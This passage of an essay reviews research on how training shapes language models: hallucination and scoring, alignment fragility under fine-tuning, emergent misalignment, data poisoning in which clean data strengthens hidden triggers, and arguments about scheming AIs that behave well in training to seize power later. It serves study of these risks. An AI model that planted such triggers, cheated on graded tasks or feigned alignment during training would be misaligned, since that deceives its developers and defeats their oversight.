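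The bound still allows some language models to avoid falsehoods. A program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues blame evaluation for the errors that remain after further training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

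"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure of its answer, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain.

This theory explains hallucinations after they were already well known. But it adds a quantity, the share of facts that occur only once in the training data, which researchers can measure in advance and compare with a base model's error rate.

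### One token in a billion

Suppose one token in a billion determines what a model does in a rare situation, such as whether an agent with access to private files sends them to a stranger. Two models are identical except that the first gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.01. The second model's loss on that token is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 nats higher, so its average loss is 4.6 billionths of a nat higher. The gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 is about 0.15, which is 33 million times as large.

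At 0.76 nats per token, a billion tokens compress to about 137 megabytes, and the second model's file would be less than one byte longer. A test set of a million tokens would probably not contain the situation. The coverage profile doesn't help much either, because with responses of 1,000 tokens, only one response in a million would change.

The difference is clear on the token itself, where the losses are 0.01 and 4.61 nats. Anyone who knew which situation to test could find it with a single example. Averaging removes the information about where the loss occurs, however low the average is.

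The example also assumes that the text contains the right conduct. Log-loss measures only how well a model predicts the text. If a character in a story leaks the files, a better predictor gives the leak a higher probability.

### A predictor of many authors

Training text comes from a huge number of people who would act differently in the same situation. Suppose 95% of the authors of a certain kind of text would refuse a request and 5% would agree to it. A good predictor gives agreement a probability of 5%. If the prompt then includes a phrase that is 30 times as common among the authors who agree, the probability rises to

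(0.05 × 30) / (0.05 × 30 + 0.95) = 61%.

Log-loss training rewards the network for making this switch. The switch is the same kind of update as in the belief-state experiments, except that the hidden state is now the kind of author. Whether a base model is cooperative or honest therefore depends on which author the prompt implies.

Fine-tuning can also select an author, sometimes by accident. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions about birds using obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then wrote like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. The base model's log-loss would not have shown that training on a list of bird names could have this effect.

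### When the objective changes

Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. One common version maximises the average reward minus β times the model's KL divergence from the starting model. At the optimum, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time. That answer earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for the rewarded answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its share from 1% to 99.6%. On responses drawn from the base model, the new model's loss averages 5.3 nats per response more than the base model's. The new model is much worse by the old objective, although training worked as intended. We also could not have determined from the base model's loss which answers would earn the reward.

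GPT-4's base model gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but the model's calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. A theorem showing that calibrated models will produce falsehoods no longer applies directly to such a model.

The base model can still have some influence because its probabilities remain a factor in the formula. If two responses earn the same reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. This may partly explain why o1 still did better on probable answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest two other explanations, that the reasoning text might contain errors that favour probable wording, or that o1 might favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers.

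### Does compression pull models back to pretraining?

Companies fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain this fragility by treating a model as a compressor of three data sets: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment, and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the third set grows, the model compresses the other two less well. According to their theorem, compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor roughly equal to the size of the pretraining set divided by that of the alignment set. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

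The theorem requires two strong assumptions. The model has to capture the exact probabilities of responses up to some length and nothing beyond it, and the probabilities in each data set have to follow a Pareto distribution, with a few common responses and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues consider the second assumption their main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that, in the theorem, the model compresses all three data sets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, when the model no longer trains on the pretraining text. The size of the pretraining data can then influence the result only through the weights, which the theorem doesn't describe.

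In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved three checkpoints from each run. They trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. The latter gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.096 nats down to 0.0002.

The losses are hard to compare, however, because the two directions use different target text. If earlier checkpoints produce more predictable responses, the backward direction has a lower floor, so a lower loss there doesn't show that the model moved back more easily.

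The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more positive examples started better, declined faster and ended up worse. A higher starting point could explain why they declined faster, but not why they ended up worse. A return to pretrained behaviour doesn't explain that either, since it should bring all the models to about the same level.

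The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues expected this from their theory, but the work on overtraining suggests another explanation, that longer pretraining makes the loss more sensitive to any change in the weights. To distinguish the two, one could fine-tune the models on data equally far from the pretraining and alignment data. A pull towards pretraining would move the models back towards their pretrained behaviour, whereas sensitivity alone would make them worse without favouring that direction.

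The general fragility was already known when Ji and colleagues proposed their theory, so only the more detailed patterns count as predictions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to single training examples. According to the paper, an aligned model is most likely to revert to earlier behaviour when trained on examples where its predictions differ most from the target.

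### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on risky financial advice can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. No theory of compression had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that a survey of experts before the discovery was published showed it was highly unexpected.

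Description length offers an explanation after the fact. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else". If all the training examples are about money, the longer rule predicts them no better. Stating the exception might add 20 bits to the rule without saving any bits in encoding the examples, so the minimum description length principle would select the shorter rule, just as it rejects the bent-coin model after ten tosses.

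Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, show that a small change to a network can make it broadly misaligned. They did this to a model with 14 billion parameters by adding rank-1 adapters to nine of its layers. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of one column and one row of numbers, so changing a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. This is consistent with broad misalignment having a short description, but it doesn't show that narrow misalignment needs a longer one.

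In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule on one narrow data set. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other questions while reaching a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the broad solution is easier to reach, although a search over schedules might miss narrow solutions.

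The effect may be less uniform than these explanations assume. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends strongly on minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent cure came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Experiments on how easily models drift back to pretraining need the same check, since a quick reversal could also come from response length.

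### Poison that works better diluted

If a model leaves out an exception because nothing in its training data requires one, adding data that do require it should change what the model learns. Clarke and colleagues observed this with risky financial advice. Training on the advice alone made the model misaligned on every prompt. When they marked the risky examples with a trigger and mixed in ordinary instructions, the model was misaligned only on prompts with the trigger.

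Their main result is that harmful examples sometimes have almost no effect until a researcher adds harmless ones. In the first experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contain no German words, and it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

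The table gives the share of responses that show the unwanted trait when the trigger is present. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking copy | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names from 1838 | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
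| Cheating on how a task is graded | A prompt asking only for a passing grade | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits mislabelled as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to safety. Developers sometimes tell a model during training that they want bad behaviour, hoping it will behave well without that instruction. Here the bad behaviour was cheating on simple tasks, and the researchers tested for harmful answers to unrelated questions. The untrained model gave such answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt. A test of the model trained only on the cheating examples would have found little wrong.

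Longer training can't explain the German result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. Either removing the names from all the examples or replacing the clean lists with general instructions eliminated the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalising the squares of the weights. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so these examples can't establish which feature goes with German. Suppose the task feature is ten times as large as the trigger feature. To produce the same output, the task needs a weight of 0.1, with a penalty of 0.01, while the trigger needs a weight of 1, with a penalty of 1. The regression therefore attributes 99%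 of the trait to the task. If Michael asks about something else, only the trigger is present, and the regression predicts 1% of the trait. When the training data includes clean lists, which contain the task without the trait, the regression has to shift the weight to the name.

Their formula for the share of the trait that appears is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)),

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how similar the two kinds are. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones.

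The penalty in ridge regression can be read as a code length. If sender and receiver agree in advance that weights follow a bell curve around zero, the number of bits needed to specify a weight to a fixed precision grows with the weight's square. Adding other examples then changes the shortest description of the same poisoned examples, which code lengths calculated separately for each example would not show.

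The researchers proposed the formula alongside the experiments and chose its constants to illustrate the shape of the curves, so it is an explanation after the fact. It also has clear failures. Under the formula, poisoned data alone can have only a small effect, however much of it there is, yet a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. With plain SGD instead of the usual optimiser, Gemma never answered in German. All the language experiments used small models and data built for the purpose.

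### Do simple goals win?

One ambitious use of description length is to predict what an AI will want. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training could produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training because this helps it gain power later. A schemer and an AI that shares its developers' aims could give the same outputs throughout training, and so have the same loss and rewards. Only a bias in the training process towards one kind of solution could then determine which of the two it produces.

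One argument for expecting AIs to scheme is that a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas an AI that isn't scheming must have goals of a particular kind, so there are more possible schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning gives false results elsewhere in deep learning. Far more networks fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually generalise. Counting the possible networks doesn't show which kind training is more likely to produce unless each network is about equally likely to result.

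The simplicity argument avoids this problem by giving short descriptions more weight. The goals developers want are complicated and full of exceptions, while some other goals take only a few words to state. If a learner weights each solution by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, a goal whose description is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. Since a schemer can have any goal, training could produce one with a goal that is among the shortest to describe.

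The first difficulty is that a goal's length depends on the description language. A goal that is short in English may take many bits to encode in a network's weights, and vice versa. After pretraining on human text, a network may already represent "what the user is asking for" as a single concept. If it has a million concepts, specifying any one of them takes about 20 bits, however long the concept would take to explain in English. The developers' goal might then take no more bits to specify than the alternatives. A complete description of a schemer must also include whatever makes it recognise training and plan around it, which could take more bits than a short goal saves.

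Simplicity can also be an argument against scheming. *Scheming AIs* discusses the hope of Hubinger and colleagues that models trained on prediction will avoid scheming because prediction is itself a simple goal. Without an agreed way to measure the length of a goal, people can use simplicity to argue either that a model will scheme or that it won't.

In the experiments with diluted poison, whether a model linked German to the task or to the name depended on the size of the features, the other examples in the data and the optimiser. A measure of how simple a goal is would have to account for all three, which the length of the two rules in English does not. The learning coefficient λ is based on the network's own weights, but it measures a whole solution rather than a goal inside it. To make a forecast about schemers, researchers would need a way to find a goal in a trained network, count the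 bits the network needs to represent it and show that training favours goals that need fewer bits.
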